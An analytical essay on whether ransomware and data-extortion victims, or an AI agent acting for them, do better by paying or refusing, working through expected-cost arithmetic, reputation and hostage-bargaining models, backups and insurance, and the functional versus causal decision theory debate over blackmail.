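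Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the leaked messages identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. This could have happened even if the gang kept its promises, because its own records of the deals identified the victims. Paying therefore created some of the evidence. One law firm in the chats had authorized $1 million but, citing LockBit, wanted proof that the gang would destroy every digital and physical copy, though no such proof exists.

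Max Smeets, who wrote a book on ransomware, found another reason to doubt that paying prevents publicity. Smeets used the seized LockBit data to compare press coverage of 100 companies that had paid with coverage of 100 that had refused. Computer Weekly reports that the companies that paid were more likely to get coverage. Payment may not have caused this, because companies in worse trouble may be more likely to pay and more interesting to journalists. Smeets regards the result as a first analysis and hopes to test it further.

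### What a gang does after a refusal

If the files are already locked, the gang can carry out its threat by doing nothing, so q depends mainly on whether the victim can recover the files some other way. Sometimes the police can help. The National Crime Agency obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys from LockBit and began contacting victims. A company with idle trucks can't count on a police raid that same week, but it can easily ask whether a key already exists.

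A gang that threatens to publish stolen data has to act to carry out the threat, but publishing files takes very little effort. In June 2026 the group ShinyHunters reportedly published data from DentaQuest, an American dental benefits administrator. ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Publishes Data Allegedly Stolen from DentaQuest, Potentially Affecting 2.6 Million People* (2026) describes a release of 234 gigabytes after negotiations failed.

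But a gang may be bluffing. After the LockBit seizure, the group renewed its threat to publish data from Fulton County, Georgia, which had refused to pay. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security firm Emsisoft, told Krebs on Security (2024) that LockBit had probably lost all the data it stole before the seizure and was trying to save face. The county still could not rule out a release. Asking for a random sample of the data, as Klue advised its customers to do, at least exposes a gang that has none.

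A gang with many victims may lose interest in any one of them. Smeets found that LockBit's affiliates spent little time searching stolen data for compromising material because they were more interested in the next target. If a victim did not pay for several weeks, the affiliates might infer that the attack had done little damage and accept less money for not publishing the data. Waiting can therefore help a victim whose data was stolen, but a victim whose files are locked loses money every day it waits.

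If a gang wants future victims to believe it, it has reason to punish those who refuse and spare those who pay. This raises q and lowers r, and both changes make payment more worthwhile. An agent has less reason to expect either behavior from a gang that does not care what victims think. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the extortion group SLSH seems uninterested in a record of consistent behavior, and that an expert who tracks it warns against engaging beyond a plain refusal, because further engagement encourages more harassment. If paying such a group leaves the chance of harm as high as refusing does, then q − r is zero and no payment is worthwhile, however small.

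Past behavior is a weak guide even for an established operation. Coveware describes a January 2020 case involving Dharma, a type of ransomware with a fairly reliable record. The attackers vanished for weeks, then said a virus had made their whole team too ill to negotiate or deliver anything. Coveware thought this was a poor excuse until the COVID-19 pandemic made it plausible. Individuals and very small groups, which made up 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, may have no record. Since no source measures q and r for a single case, an agent can do better by working backward from D and L. If D = $200,000 and L = $1,000,000, it needs to decide only whether payment would cut the chance of harm by more than 20 percentage points, plus an allowance for F.

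### Estimating the loss and making it smaller

The final price may differ from the original demand. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 victims, of which 507 organizations disclosed both the demand and the payment. Of these, 51% paid less than the demand, 30% paid exactly that amount and 18% paid more. In one negotiation in the Silent Ransom Group's chats, the gang mocked an opening offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero", and the records ended with a contract for $6 million. An agent that plans to negotiate should base its calculation on the price it expects to reach, and recalculate if the gang raises the price.

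The loss, L, is easy to overstate because it should include only harm that payment could avert. Sophos found an average recovery cost of $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, and a median of $375,000. These figures cover victims who paid as well as those who refused. The freight company will have to rebuild its servers and find out how the gang got in whether or not it pays, so L should exclude those costs.

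The same problem affects data theft. *Out of the Crypt*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives an average cost of $5.08 million and argues that disclosure deadlines, fines and lawsuits put pressure on companies to pay. But according to Coveware, payment rarely removes the duty to notify regulators and customers. If Coveware is right, companies bear most of the cost of notification whether or not they pay, and L is the extra harm from publication. That harm could still be large, since customers whose records appear online have more grounds to sue.

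A working backup reduces L. With q and r as in the running example, paying $200,000 is worthwhile only if L is above $200,000 / (0.8 − 0.3) = $400,000. Suppose the company finds it can restore enough records to run most of its trucks, so losing the rest permanently would cost only $300,000. Paying is then worth at most $150,000, and the agent should refuse the $200,000 demand. The agent should therefore try to restore the files before it negotiates, or at least before it pays.

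Ransomware victims restore their data from backups more often than is usually assumed. In Sophos's survey, 66% of organizations whose data was encrypted used backups to recover it, 48% paid and got data back, and only 2% recovered nothing. The first two figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of these victims did both, and some of them may have paid for files they could have restored themselves. The 2% is not the failure rate of payment, because it includes victims who never paid and leaves out any who paid for a key that did not work but recovered from a backup.

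Backups don't help with stolen data, and Unit 42 lists better backups among the reasons gangs have moved toward data theft. When data is stolen, the company can reduce L by telling the people affected before the gang does. Suppose $600,000 of the $1,000,000 loss would come from customers who left because they learned of the theft from criminals. If the company told them early and kept their business, L would fall to $400,000. The most it would be worth paying would drop from $100,000 to $40,000, and the expected cost of refusing would drop from $600,000 to $240,000.

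Early disclosure is therefore worth up to $360,000 to a company that intends to refuse. But some customers will leave however they hear the news, and it might otherwise never have come out. If the law requires the company to tell them anyway, it loses little by doing so before the gang's deadline. The user with the photographs has no such duty. Telling family and an employer would take away much of the stranger's power, but it would also cause part of the harm, which the stranger may never have meant to carry out.

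## Working out whether a policy of refusal costs less

Each time a gang locks the freight company's files, paying costs $500,000 on average and refusing costs $800,000. The yearly cost of a policy also depends on how many threats it attracts.

Let nP be the number of threats the company would receive in a year if it paid as a rule, and nR the number if it refused as a rule. The expected yearly costs are

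paying: nP × (D + rL)

refusing: nR × qL.

Refusing is cheaper when

nR / nP < (D + rL) / (qL).

In the running example, the right-hand side is $500,000 / $800,000 = 0.625, so a refusal policy must deter 37.5% of threats to break even. Suppose the company would receive 0.4 threats a year, or two every five years, if it always paid.

| Policy | Threats a year | Expected yearly cost | Yearly chance of losing $1,000,000 |
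|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.4 | $200,000 | 12% |
| Refuse, with strong deterrence | 0.1 | $80,000 | 8% |
| Refuse, with weak deterrence | 0.3 | $240,000 | 24% |

If refusing deters three quarters of threats, it costs less on average than paying and makes a loss that might bankrupt the company less likely. If it deters only a quarter, it costs more on average than paying and doubles the chance of that loss.

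The break-even point depends on the size of the demand. If the gang asked for only $50,000, the right-hand side would fall to 0.44, and refusal would have to deter more than 56% of threats to cost less. A modest demand is therefore harder to refuse as a matter of policy, just as it is in the single case. With the figures for data-theft extortion, the right-hand side is $700,000 / $600,000, or about 1.17, so refusing costs less even if it deters nobody.

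The company follows only one policy at a time, so it can never observe both nP and nR at the same time. It has to estimate at least one of them from other victims' experience or from what an attack is worth to a gang.

### What an attack is worth to the gang

Suppose a gang must spend $20,000 to break into a company like this one and lock its files. If it demands $200,000, the attack is worthwhile when the gang thinks the chance of payment is above 10% ($20,000 / $200,000). Lowering its estimate from 90% to 30% therefore would not stop the attack, but lowering it from 15% to 5% would. Because costs differ between gangs, the total number of attacks will fall more gradually.

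Security measures raise this threshold. If half of all break-ins fail, a gang spends $40,000 per successful break-in and needs a chance of payment above 20%. But this calculation applies only before the gang spends the money. Once it is inside the servers, sending a ransom note costs almost nothing, so it may as well try even a company with a firm reputation for refusing.

A gang that chooses its targets individually can take each one's policy into account. If it believes that the freight company would pay only 5% of the time, it expects to collect $10,000 from an attack that costs $20,000, so it leaves the company alone. The company's policy protects it even if every other company pays.

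Many gangs know much less than that. Suppose they cannot tell 1,000 victims apart, and 20% of those victims pay. An attack brings in $40,000 on average, twice what it costs. If the freight company would have paid but now refuses, 199 victims pay instead of 200. The payment rate falls to 19.9% and the average takings to $39,800, which is too small a drop to deter anyone. The company has accepted an extra $300,000 in expected costs without making itself or anyone else safer.

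If average victims adopt refusal, more than half of the pool must do so before attacks become unprofitable, because four out of five would have refused anyway. That many separate companies are unlikely to coordinate, but they might use the same software. If one AI model answered for 600 average victims and always refused, it would lower the payment rate to 8% by itself.

Dey and Lahiri (2021), in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?*, model the same problem with two firms. Each ransom either firm pays raises both firms' risk of a breach in the next period. Neither can see whether the other paid, so neither can reward the other for refusing. Their formulas also work with the freight company's expected costs of $500,000 and $800,000. Assume that each firm has a 10% risk of a breach in every period, that each payment adds 30 percentage points to both firms' risk in the next, and that a dollar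 in the next period is worth 90 cents now. One firm's total expected cost, starting from a period without a breach, is then as follows.

| | The other firm refuses | The other firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm refuses** | $720,000 | $986,000 |
| **This firm pays** | $616,000 | $978,000 |

Each firm does better by paying, whether or not the other pays, but when both pay, each loses $258,000 more than if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a legal ban on payment would leave both firms better off. But if each payment adds only 20 percentage points to the risk, each firm loses $703,000 when both pay, less than the $720,000 it loses under a ban. Dey and Lahiri conclude that a ban helps only in limited circumstances. In their model, the basic risk of a breach remains even if nobody pays, so they understate the case for a ban if universal refusal would drive gangs out of business.

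### Why gangs may not believe a refusal policy

Even if every gang can see a company's policy of refusing to pay, the company has to convince them that it will follow the policy. Once a threat arrives, refusing costs $300,000 more than paying, and the gangs can work this out too.

The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated the difficulty in 1978 with a chain store that faces a known number of possible rivals, one after another in different towns. If a rival opens a shop, the chain store can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market. Reasoning backward from the last rival leads to the conclusion that the chain store never fights, even though it would seem sensible to fight the early rivals to scare off the later ones. After the last rival has opened, the chain store has nobody left to scare, so it shares the market. The last rival knows this and opens whatever has happened before.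 Fighting the second-to-last rival therefore cannot scare off the last one, so the chain store shares that market too. The same argument applies to each earlier rival in turn.

If we replace the rivals with gangs and the price war with refusal, the freight company pays every ransom. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) traces this result to the assumption that everyone knows the chain store's true interests, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Under that assumption, even a rival who has watched the store fight every earlier rival expects it to give way.

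Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) shows that the outcome changes if rivals think there is a small chance that the chain store enjoys fighting. An ordinary chain store then has a reason to fight too, because a single concession would reveal that it is ordinary and encourage every later rival to enter. In one of their examples, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep rivals out as long as more than ten encounters remain. Near the end, an ordinary store fights only some of the time, and rivals begin to test it.

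In this model, a gang stays away if it thinks the chance that the company is truly stubborn is greater than bⁿ, where n is the number of possible threats left, including its own, and b is the share of the ransom left after the cost of the attack. In the running example, b = $180,000 / $200,000 = 0.9. In Kreps and Wilson's example, b is 0.5, as it would be here if an attack cost the gang $100,000.

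| Initial chance that the company is truly stubborn | Possible threats needed if an attack costs $100,000 | Possible threats needed if an attack costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 66 |

A reputation for refusing is much harder to use when gangs risk little by attacking, because they can test whether the company is bluffing. At 0.4 threats a year, the freight company would take 55 years to receive 22 threats. A government or a large insurer would receive that many much sooner. So would an AI model that handled threats for 1,000 such companies, if gangs treated its answers as a single record.

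Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result from a different doubt. In their model, rivals suspect that the chain store may follow a rule, such as always fighting or always sharing, whatever its interests. Even a very slight suspicion can support deterrence if enough rivals are still to come. People have better grounds to suspect this of software, which may really be following a rule somebody wrote.

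The value of a reputation also depends on how much the company cares about the future. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, an ordinary company with the freight company's costs gives in to the first threat if it counts a dollar lost to the next threat as less than 37.5 cents today. A manager who expects to change jobs before the next threat could easily give future losses that little weight.

In both models, later challengers see how the company answered earlier ones, but Dey and Lahiri point out that companies usually pay ransoms in secret. A gang knows which victims paid it, but it may know little about those who paid or refused other gangs. The company would therefore have to publicize its refusals, which it might find embarrassing.

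A gang that threatens the company also has a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's model of two parties who meet repeatedly, each unsure how tough the other is, both may keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give in first. If one gang keeps returning to the freight company, a refusal policy could lead to a long and expensive contest before it deters anything.

### When a pledge never to bargain fails

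Governments have long tried to solve this problem by announcing that they will never bargain with hostage-takers. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) examines when a government would want to commit itself to this policy. In the model, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely a hostage-taking is to fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain from it. If they seize hostages, the government decides whether to give in.

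Sandler returned to the model with a different co-author. According to Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, a pledge never to bargain is fully effective only under four conditions:

- the terrorists believe the pledge
- the government knows in advance what refusing will cost it
- the terrorists gain nothing from an attack except through concessions
- the government spends enough on protection to prevent attacks from succeeding

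Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these holds in practice. The government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostages will be. If the terrorists capture somebody important enough, refusing may harm the government more than breaking the pledge would, and it may give in. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the government will later want to depart from a plan that looked best at the start.

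The freight company would have the same problem if a gang locked something far more valuable than dispatch records. If the loss were $5,000,000 instead of $1,000,000 and the other figures stayed the same, refusing would cost $4,000,000 on average and paying would cost $1,700,000. A company that made its pledge with the smaller loss in mind would then save an average of $2,300,000 by breaking it.

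Lapan and Sandler's remedy is a commitment backed by a constitutional amendment or a heavy punishment for officials who give in. A company might sign a contract to forfeit money if it ever pays a ransom. In the running example, a forfeit of just over $300,000 would make refusing cheaper than paying, but with the larger loss, the forfeit would have to exceed $2,300,000. Any fixed forfeit therefore leaves the gang with a reason to look for something valuable enough to outweigh it.

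The condition about other gains matters for stolen data. If a gang can sell what it copies for $30,000, an attack that costs $20,000 makes a profit even if no victim pays. Sandler and Arce note that fanatical terrorists may also attack for publicity or martyrdom. A refusal policy can't remove these incentives, so the principal would suffer the consequences of refusing with little deterrence.

### How backups and insurance change the demand

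So far the demand has stayed at $200,000 whatever the company does. But the gang chooses the demand, and it will ask for less if it expects to get less. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) works out the best demand by adapting another of Selten's models, designed for kidnapping. The gang names a price and the victim may offer less. The further the offer falls short of the demand, the more likely the gang is to destroy the files in anger.

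Let W be the most that recovering the files is worth to the victim, and a the chance that the gang destroys them if the victim offers nothing. If the gang knows W and has no fear of the police, its best demand is

a / (1 + a) × W.

For the freight company, W is (q − r)L = $500,000. If a is two thirds, the formula gives 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000, the demand in the running example. If the victim thought there was no risk that the gang would destroy the files, the gang could not demand anything, because it would rather accept any offer than get nothing. A gang therefore gains from seeming irrational, as Ellsberg argued. Cartwright and colleagues argue that a gang can seem irrational and still have a reputation for returning files to victims who pay in full, though the two reputations are hard to build at the same time.

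Good backups lower W, and the demand falls with it. If backups cut the freight company's possible loss to $500,000, W is $250,000 and the gang asks for $100,000. Paying then costs $250,000 and refusing costs $400,000. Both figures are half what they were, so refusal still has to deter 37.5% of threats. The agent cannot assume that backups will make refusal cheaper, because a gang that knows about them can lower its demand until paying is attractive again.

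Backups can still make attacks unprofitable. If every company in the pool had the same backups and 20% of them paid $100,000, an attack would bring in $20,000 on average, exactly what it costs. Any further improvement in backups would make attacks lose money. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models this effect with 100 identical organizations. When backups were very cheap, the organizations made enough of them to deter the attacker. At somewhat higher prices, they would still have done best to deter the attacker together, but each one spent less on backups to save money, and the attacks went ahead.

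Laszka and colleagues also divided the organizations into two groups, such as hospitals and universities. When data loss became more costly for one group, the attacker concentrated on it and the other group became safer. Conversely, if a company makes itself a poor target through backups or a visible refusal policy, some of the attacks it avoids will probably fall on others. A company that cares only about its own losses can ignore this, but a developer whose model serves both groups can't count those attacks as deterred.

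In *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020) analyze a game in which neither side has complete information about the other. They find that a backup is not always beneficial once its cost is included.

Cartwright and colleagues also consider a gang that doesn't know how much a particular victim would pay. Suppose recovery is worth $500,000 to 200 of 1,000 victims and $80,000 to the other 800. By the same formula, the gang can ask for $200,000, which only the first group will pay, or $32,000, which everyone will pay. The higher price brings in an average of $40,000 per attack and the lower price $32,000, so the gang chooses the higher one. The payment rate is then 20%, because the other 800 victims refuse on account of the price, not because they have a refusal policy.

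If 100 of the 200 payers adopted a refusal policy, the gang's average takings at the higher price would fall to $20,000 per attack. But the gang could then drop its price to $32,000, collect from the remaining 900 victims, and earn $28,800 per attack. If all 200 refused, it would still earn $25,600 per attack at the lower price. A falling payment rate may therefore lead to smaller demands before it leads to fewer attacks, and estimates of nR should allow for this.

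Insurance can raise or lower the demand. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, which draws on interviews with 65 professionals, describes ways in which cover encourages payment and ways in which it discourages it. If the freight company's insurer reimburses 80% of any ransom but none of the other losses, the company has reason to pay up to $500,000 / 0.2 = $2,500,000. If the insurer instead reimburses 80% of the loss from missing files but none of the ransom, the company has reason to pay at most $100,000.

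A gang that has broken into the company's servers may be able to read the insurance policy and set its demand accordingly. An agent that manages the company's files can at least keep such documents and any written limit on ransom spending away from the systems a gang is likely to reach first.

### Alternatives to refusing every time

A principal that does not want to refuse every demand could set a limit on what it will pay. *To pay or not* shows that a gang gains nothing by demanding more than its victim can pay. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), which adds reputation and several rounds of offers to an earlier ransomware game, also assumes that an attacker has no interest in demanding more than the victim can afford. A limit that the principal sets for itself might have the same effect if the gang knows about it and believes it.

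The principal could also pay at random. If a company pays 9% of the time, a gang that demands $200,000 gets $18,000 on average, which is less than the $20,000 the attack costs. Random choices are common in these models. Kreps and Wilson's chain store randomizes in its last few encounters, and Fang and colleagues also find equilibria in which the players randomize.

The following table assumes that gangs know the policy, believe it, and accept the limit where there is one. The last column gives the company's expected cost when a threat arrives despite the policy.

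| Policy | Gang's average takings | Is a $20,000 attack worthwhile? | Company's cost per threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay the $200,000 demand | $200,000 | Yes | $500,000 |
| Pay up to $50,000 | $50,000 | Yes | $350,000 |
| Pay up to $15,000 | $15,000 | No | $315,000 |
| Pay $200,000 in 9% of cases | $18,000 | No | $773,000 |
| Never pay | $0 | No | $800,000 |

On these assumptions, a limit of $15,000 deters the gang as well as total refusal does and costs the company much less when deterrence fails. A limit of $50,000 is less useful because attacks remain profitable. At 0.4 threats a year, it costs the company $140,000, which is less than always paying but more than a refusal policy with strong deterrence.

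The low limit attracts anyone who can attack for less than $15,000, and a phishing campaign might cost far less than that. A gang that has demanded $200,000 may also reject $15,000. In Cartwright and colleagues' model, with a set to two thirds, there is a 62% chance that the gang destroys the files after such a low offer. This raises the company's expected cost to about $614,000, which is still less than the cost of refusing outright.

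Paying at random saves only $27,000 per threat compared with never paying, and a gang can exploit it. If the gang raises its demand to $300,000, a 9% chance of payment is worth $27,000, which makes the attack profitable again. If the agent makes a new random choice each time it receives a message, the gang can keep writing, and after eight messages it would have a 53% chance of having been paid at least once. To prevent this, the agent would have to choose once for each threat and keep to the result, even if the gang came back under another name.

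Total refusal has the highest cost per threat in the table, but it is the easiest policy for outsiders to check. A single known payment proves that the company has broken it, but after watching a company face three or four threats, nobody could reliably tell whether it pays 9% or 30% of the time.

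## Whether to keep refusing once a threat has been made

Suppose the freight company has announced a refusal policy to deter attacks, and a gang locks its files anyway. Paying the $200,000 demand would now cost the company $500,000 on average, and refusing would cost $800,000, so it can expect to save $300,000 by breaking the policy.

The agent might still refuse to discourage later gangs, as in the reputation models. It no longer has that reason if nobody will ever learn what the company did and no gang will attack it again. An agent that follows causal decision theory then pays, but one that follows functional decision theory may refuse, because the gang may have picked the company by predicting its answer.

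### A blackmailer who threatens only people who will pay

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the disagreement with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She writes a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The target then receives a blackmail letter from her.

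The threatener cannot back down, because she has made the kind of irrevocable commitment that Schelling and Ellsberg described. A target who reasons causally takes the past as fixed and works through the choice as follows.

1. The program is already running, and nothing the target does now can change that.
2. Paying loses $1,000.
3. Refusing loses $1,000,000.
4. Paying is therefore better.

The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, so she knows that it is safe to threaten a causal reasoner.

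A functional reasoner treats its decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results everywhere that somebody runs or predicts the procedure. The blackmailer predicted the target's answer by working out what the procedure would do on receiving her letter, so her prediction matches the target's answer, as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. When the reasoner compares yielding with refusing, it therefore includes what the blackmailer would have done if she had predicted each answer.

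1. If the procedure's output is "pay", the blackmailer predicted payment and started the program, and the target loses $1,000.
2. If the output is "refuse", she predicted refusal and never started the program, and the target loses nothing.
3. Refusing is therefore better.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it makes no sense to imagine the decision changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same. They do not suppose that the decision sends a signal into the past.

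XOR blackmail, a variant of a problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), looks similar. A truthful predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding $1,000 only if the house has termites and the owner will refuse, or the house has no termites and the owner will pay. Paying doesn't change whether the house has termites, so agents who follow causal or functional decision theory refuse.

### How accurate the prediction has to be

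A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends the letter to an agent that follows functional decision theory, because she knows it would refuse to pay. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a few such agents will receive the letter. They must then decide whether to keep refusing and lose $1,000,000, even though their policy of refusing did not prevent the threat.

Let a be the chance that the threatener predicts the target's answer correctly, whatever that answer is. A target that would pay receives a threat with probability a, and a target that would refuse receives one with probability 1 − a. Before anyone makes a prediction, the expected costs are

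paying: a × (D + rL)

refusing: (1 − a) × qL.

Refusing is cheaper when

a > qL / (D + rL + qL).

In the running example, the threshold on the right-hand side is $800,000 / $1,300,000, or about 0.615. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the gang needs to predict only somewhat better than chance for refusal to be the better choice. In mechanical blackmail, payment always works (q = 1 and r = 0), and the threshold is $1,000,000 / $1,001,000, or about 0.999.

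| Case | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing | Accuracy above which refusing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | $500,000 | $800,000 | 0.615 |
| Running example with a $1,000 demand | $301,000 | $800,000 | 0.727 |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| Mechanical blackmail with a $1 demand | $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

The threshold rises as the demand shrinks, but in the running example it never gets much above 0.727, because a company that pays still has a 30% chance of losing its records. Mechanical blackmail is an unusually hard case for refusal because a small payment removes the whole danger.

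Yudkowsky and Soares use a slightly different model of error, in which a target that would pay always receives the letter and a target that would refuse receives it by mistake 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an agent that follows functional decision theory refuses, even after it has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer misjudged it. At an error rate of 0.11% (the paper gives 0.011%, apparently a slip), refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the same agent would pay.

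The formula for a is the break-even calculation for a refusal policy, with (1 − a) / a in place of nR / nP. Causal and functional reasoners both accept that calculation when choosing a policy in advance, but only the functional reasoner keeps using it after the threat has arrived.

### Why indiscriminate ransomware fits badly

The July 2026 essay *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* applies this kind of model to ransomware. In the essay's example, a gang loses money when a company refuses to pay, so it first predicts each company's answer and attacks only those it expects to pay.

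A gang that sends the same infected attachment to thousands of addresses and locks whatever it reaches hasn't predicted anything about the freight company, and would have attacked a company that refuses just as readily. Since a policy of refusing would not have prevented the attack, a functional reasoner pays, as a causal reasoner does.

Even a gang that chooses its victims may not fit the model. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) points out that people can predict a choice without modeling the reasoning behind it, for instance from whether the person choosing is Scottish or English. On the most natural reading of the theory, an agent should treat such a prediction as a mere correlation and ignore it. A gang that attacks freight companies because they usually pay is making this kind of prediction. It is relying on what it knows about the industry, so this company's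 agent could not have deterred it by being disposed to refuse.

MacAskill objects that functional decision theory's advice may reverse somewhere between a crude forecast and a model of somebody's reasoning, although there is no sharp line between the two. He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines are running the same procedure. A calculator that prints a minus sign wherever an ordinary one prints none might be computing something different, or the same thing in another notation. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed the theory, leave open how to work out what else would change if a procedure gave a different output.

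*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* treats the link as something to test, which avoids the philosophical question. Its agent starts from the causal answer, looks for evidence that other parts of the world respond to its way of deciding, and weights each possible link by the chance that it is real. Let p be the chance that the gang would have stayed away if this company were going to refuse. Refusing is then cheaper if p is above 37.5%, which is also the share of threats a refusal policy must deter to break even.

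Suppose p is one half, and ten companies like this one each attract the interest of one gang. If all ten would pay, all ten are attacked and they lose $5,000,000 in total. If all ten would refuse, five gangs stay away and the other five attack, and the companies lose $4,000,000. The policy of refusing saves $2,500,000 on the attacks that never happen and adds $1,500,000 to the cost of those that do. But each company that receives a ransom note loses $300,000 more by refusing than by paying, so an agent that studied only its own record of attacks would conclude that refusing had never helped.

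A widely used agent may have another reason to refuse, even if the gangs don't predict how any victim will respond. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason identically in separate rooms. A causal reasoner defects because its choice has no effect on its twin, while a functional reasoner cooperates because the same reasoning will settle both choices. In the earlier example based on Dey and Lahiri's model, each of two firms saved money by paying, regardless of what the other did. If copies of one agent decided for both firms in the same circumstances, either both would pay or both would refuse. A functional reasoner would compare a cost of $978,000 per firm if both pay with $720,000 if both refuse, and it would refuse.

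### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published objections to its theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz imagines someone whose secret would ruin them if exposed. A blackmailer who is extremely reliable but not infallible at predicting people demands a single payment of $1. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would be useless as a signal. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Someone who follows functional decision theory refuses because people who refuse rarely receive such demands, but this victim has already received one. Schwarz writes that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," so a victim who refuses knowingly chooses the worse of the two outcomes still available.

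In January 2019 a reader replied that refusers are more likely to do better than worse. Suppose a mechanical blackmailer demands $1,000 and predicts correctly in 99.99% of cases whether someone will pay. It considers 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse. The payers lose almost $10 million in total. On average, one refuser receives the letter by mistake and loses $1 million, while the other 9,999 lose nothing.

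Schwarz accepted that purely selfish functional reasoners often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test of a theory of rational choice. Schwarz preferred to compare theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. By that standard, selfish causal reasoners generally do better. When both face the $1 demand, for example, the causal reasoner loses $1 and the functional reasoner is ruined. Schwarz conceded that there was no way to prove this comparison fairer.

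In 2022 another reader objected that a functional reasoner would pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer sometimes threatened people without predicting them. Schwarz agreed that this could happen, but replied that one can still describe a blackmailer reliable enough to make a functional reasoner refuse to pay $1. Both are right, but if ruin costs $1,000,000, Schwarz's blackmailer must make fewer than about one mistake in a million. An agent will hardly ever have grounds for so much confidence in a stranger's predictions, so the example shows what the theory implies in principle but seldom what an agent would do about a real demand for $1.

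MacAskill has a more extreme version. Somebody must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that they would take the right one, and she left a note saying so. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. A functional reasoner takes the left box and burns, unless it values its life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill argues that this breaks the basic principle that somebody who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the best outcome.

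Abram Demski, who works on related theories, replied to MacAskill that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the note appeared, and that a decision problem should include an account of how people get into it. MacAskill had objected that this approach would make someone who used to expect to prefer avocado choose an avocado sandwich even after discovering that they prefer hummus. Demski answered that even by the earlier probabilities, the best policy is to choose whichever filling one turns out to like. A policy can therefore respond to evidence, so the freight company could decide in advance to refuse if its backups work and to reconsider if they don't. But it cannot treat the arrival of a ransom note as a reason to start paying, because a gang that predicted this would send the note.

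*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sums up the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". It expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle which of them is correct. Schwarz also accepts that an engineer building an agent should consider which threats it will face over its lifetime, but notes that the best agent to build is not necessarily a functional reasoner. If somebody punished functional reasoners for being what they are, the engineer would be wise to build something else.

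Levinstein and Soares defended the theory in a peer-reviewed paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), but it has won over very few academic specialists. *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong*, a critical essay from June 2026, puts the number at zero and reports that even Levinstein doesn't hold the theory. A designer who relies on it is building an agent whose refusal most specialists would call a mistake.

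### Does a rational intention make the act rational?

Philosophers argued about the same problem during the Cold War. A government may prevent a nuclear attack by intending to retaliate, although retaliating after an attack would only kill more people. The freight company's intention to refuse has the same structure, because it concerns a situation the company hopes never to face.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, argued that it could be right to form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. He also argued that a rational and morally good agent could not have this intention. Such an agent would foresee having no good reason to retaliate, and one cannot sincerely intend to do something while expecting to decide against it.

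Kavka later illustrated the difficulty with the toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, but they can collect the money without drinking it. Once they have the money, they will have no reason to drink, and if they foresee this, they may be unable to form the intention.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. As MacIntosh (1991) summarizes his argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, it is rational to have an intention if having it best serves a person's interests, and it is then rational to act on it, even when the act itself does not best serve those interests. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly holds that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. On this view, if the freight company was right to adopt its refusal policy, it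 is right to follow the policy now and bear the extra $300,000.

Parfit (2001) rejected the step from the intention to the act, arguing that it may be rational to give oneself a disposition and still irrational to act on it. He also pointed out that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. The freight company benefits from being disposed to refuse before the attack, but once the files are locked, it would benefit from being disposed to pay. If Gauthier's argument justifies acting on whichever disposition is useful, it is unclear why the company should act on the earlier one. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also concludes that Gauthier's argument fails.

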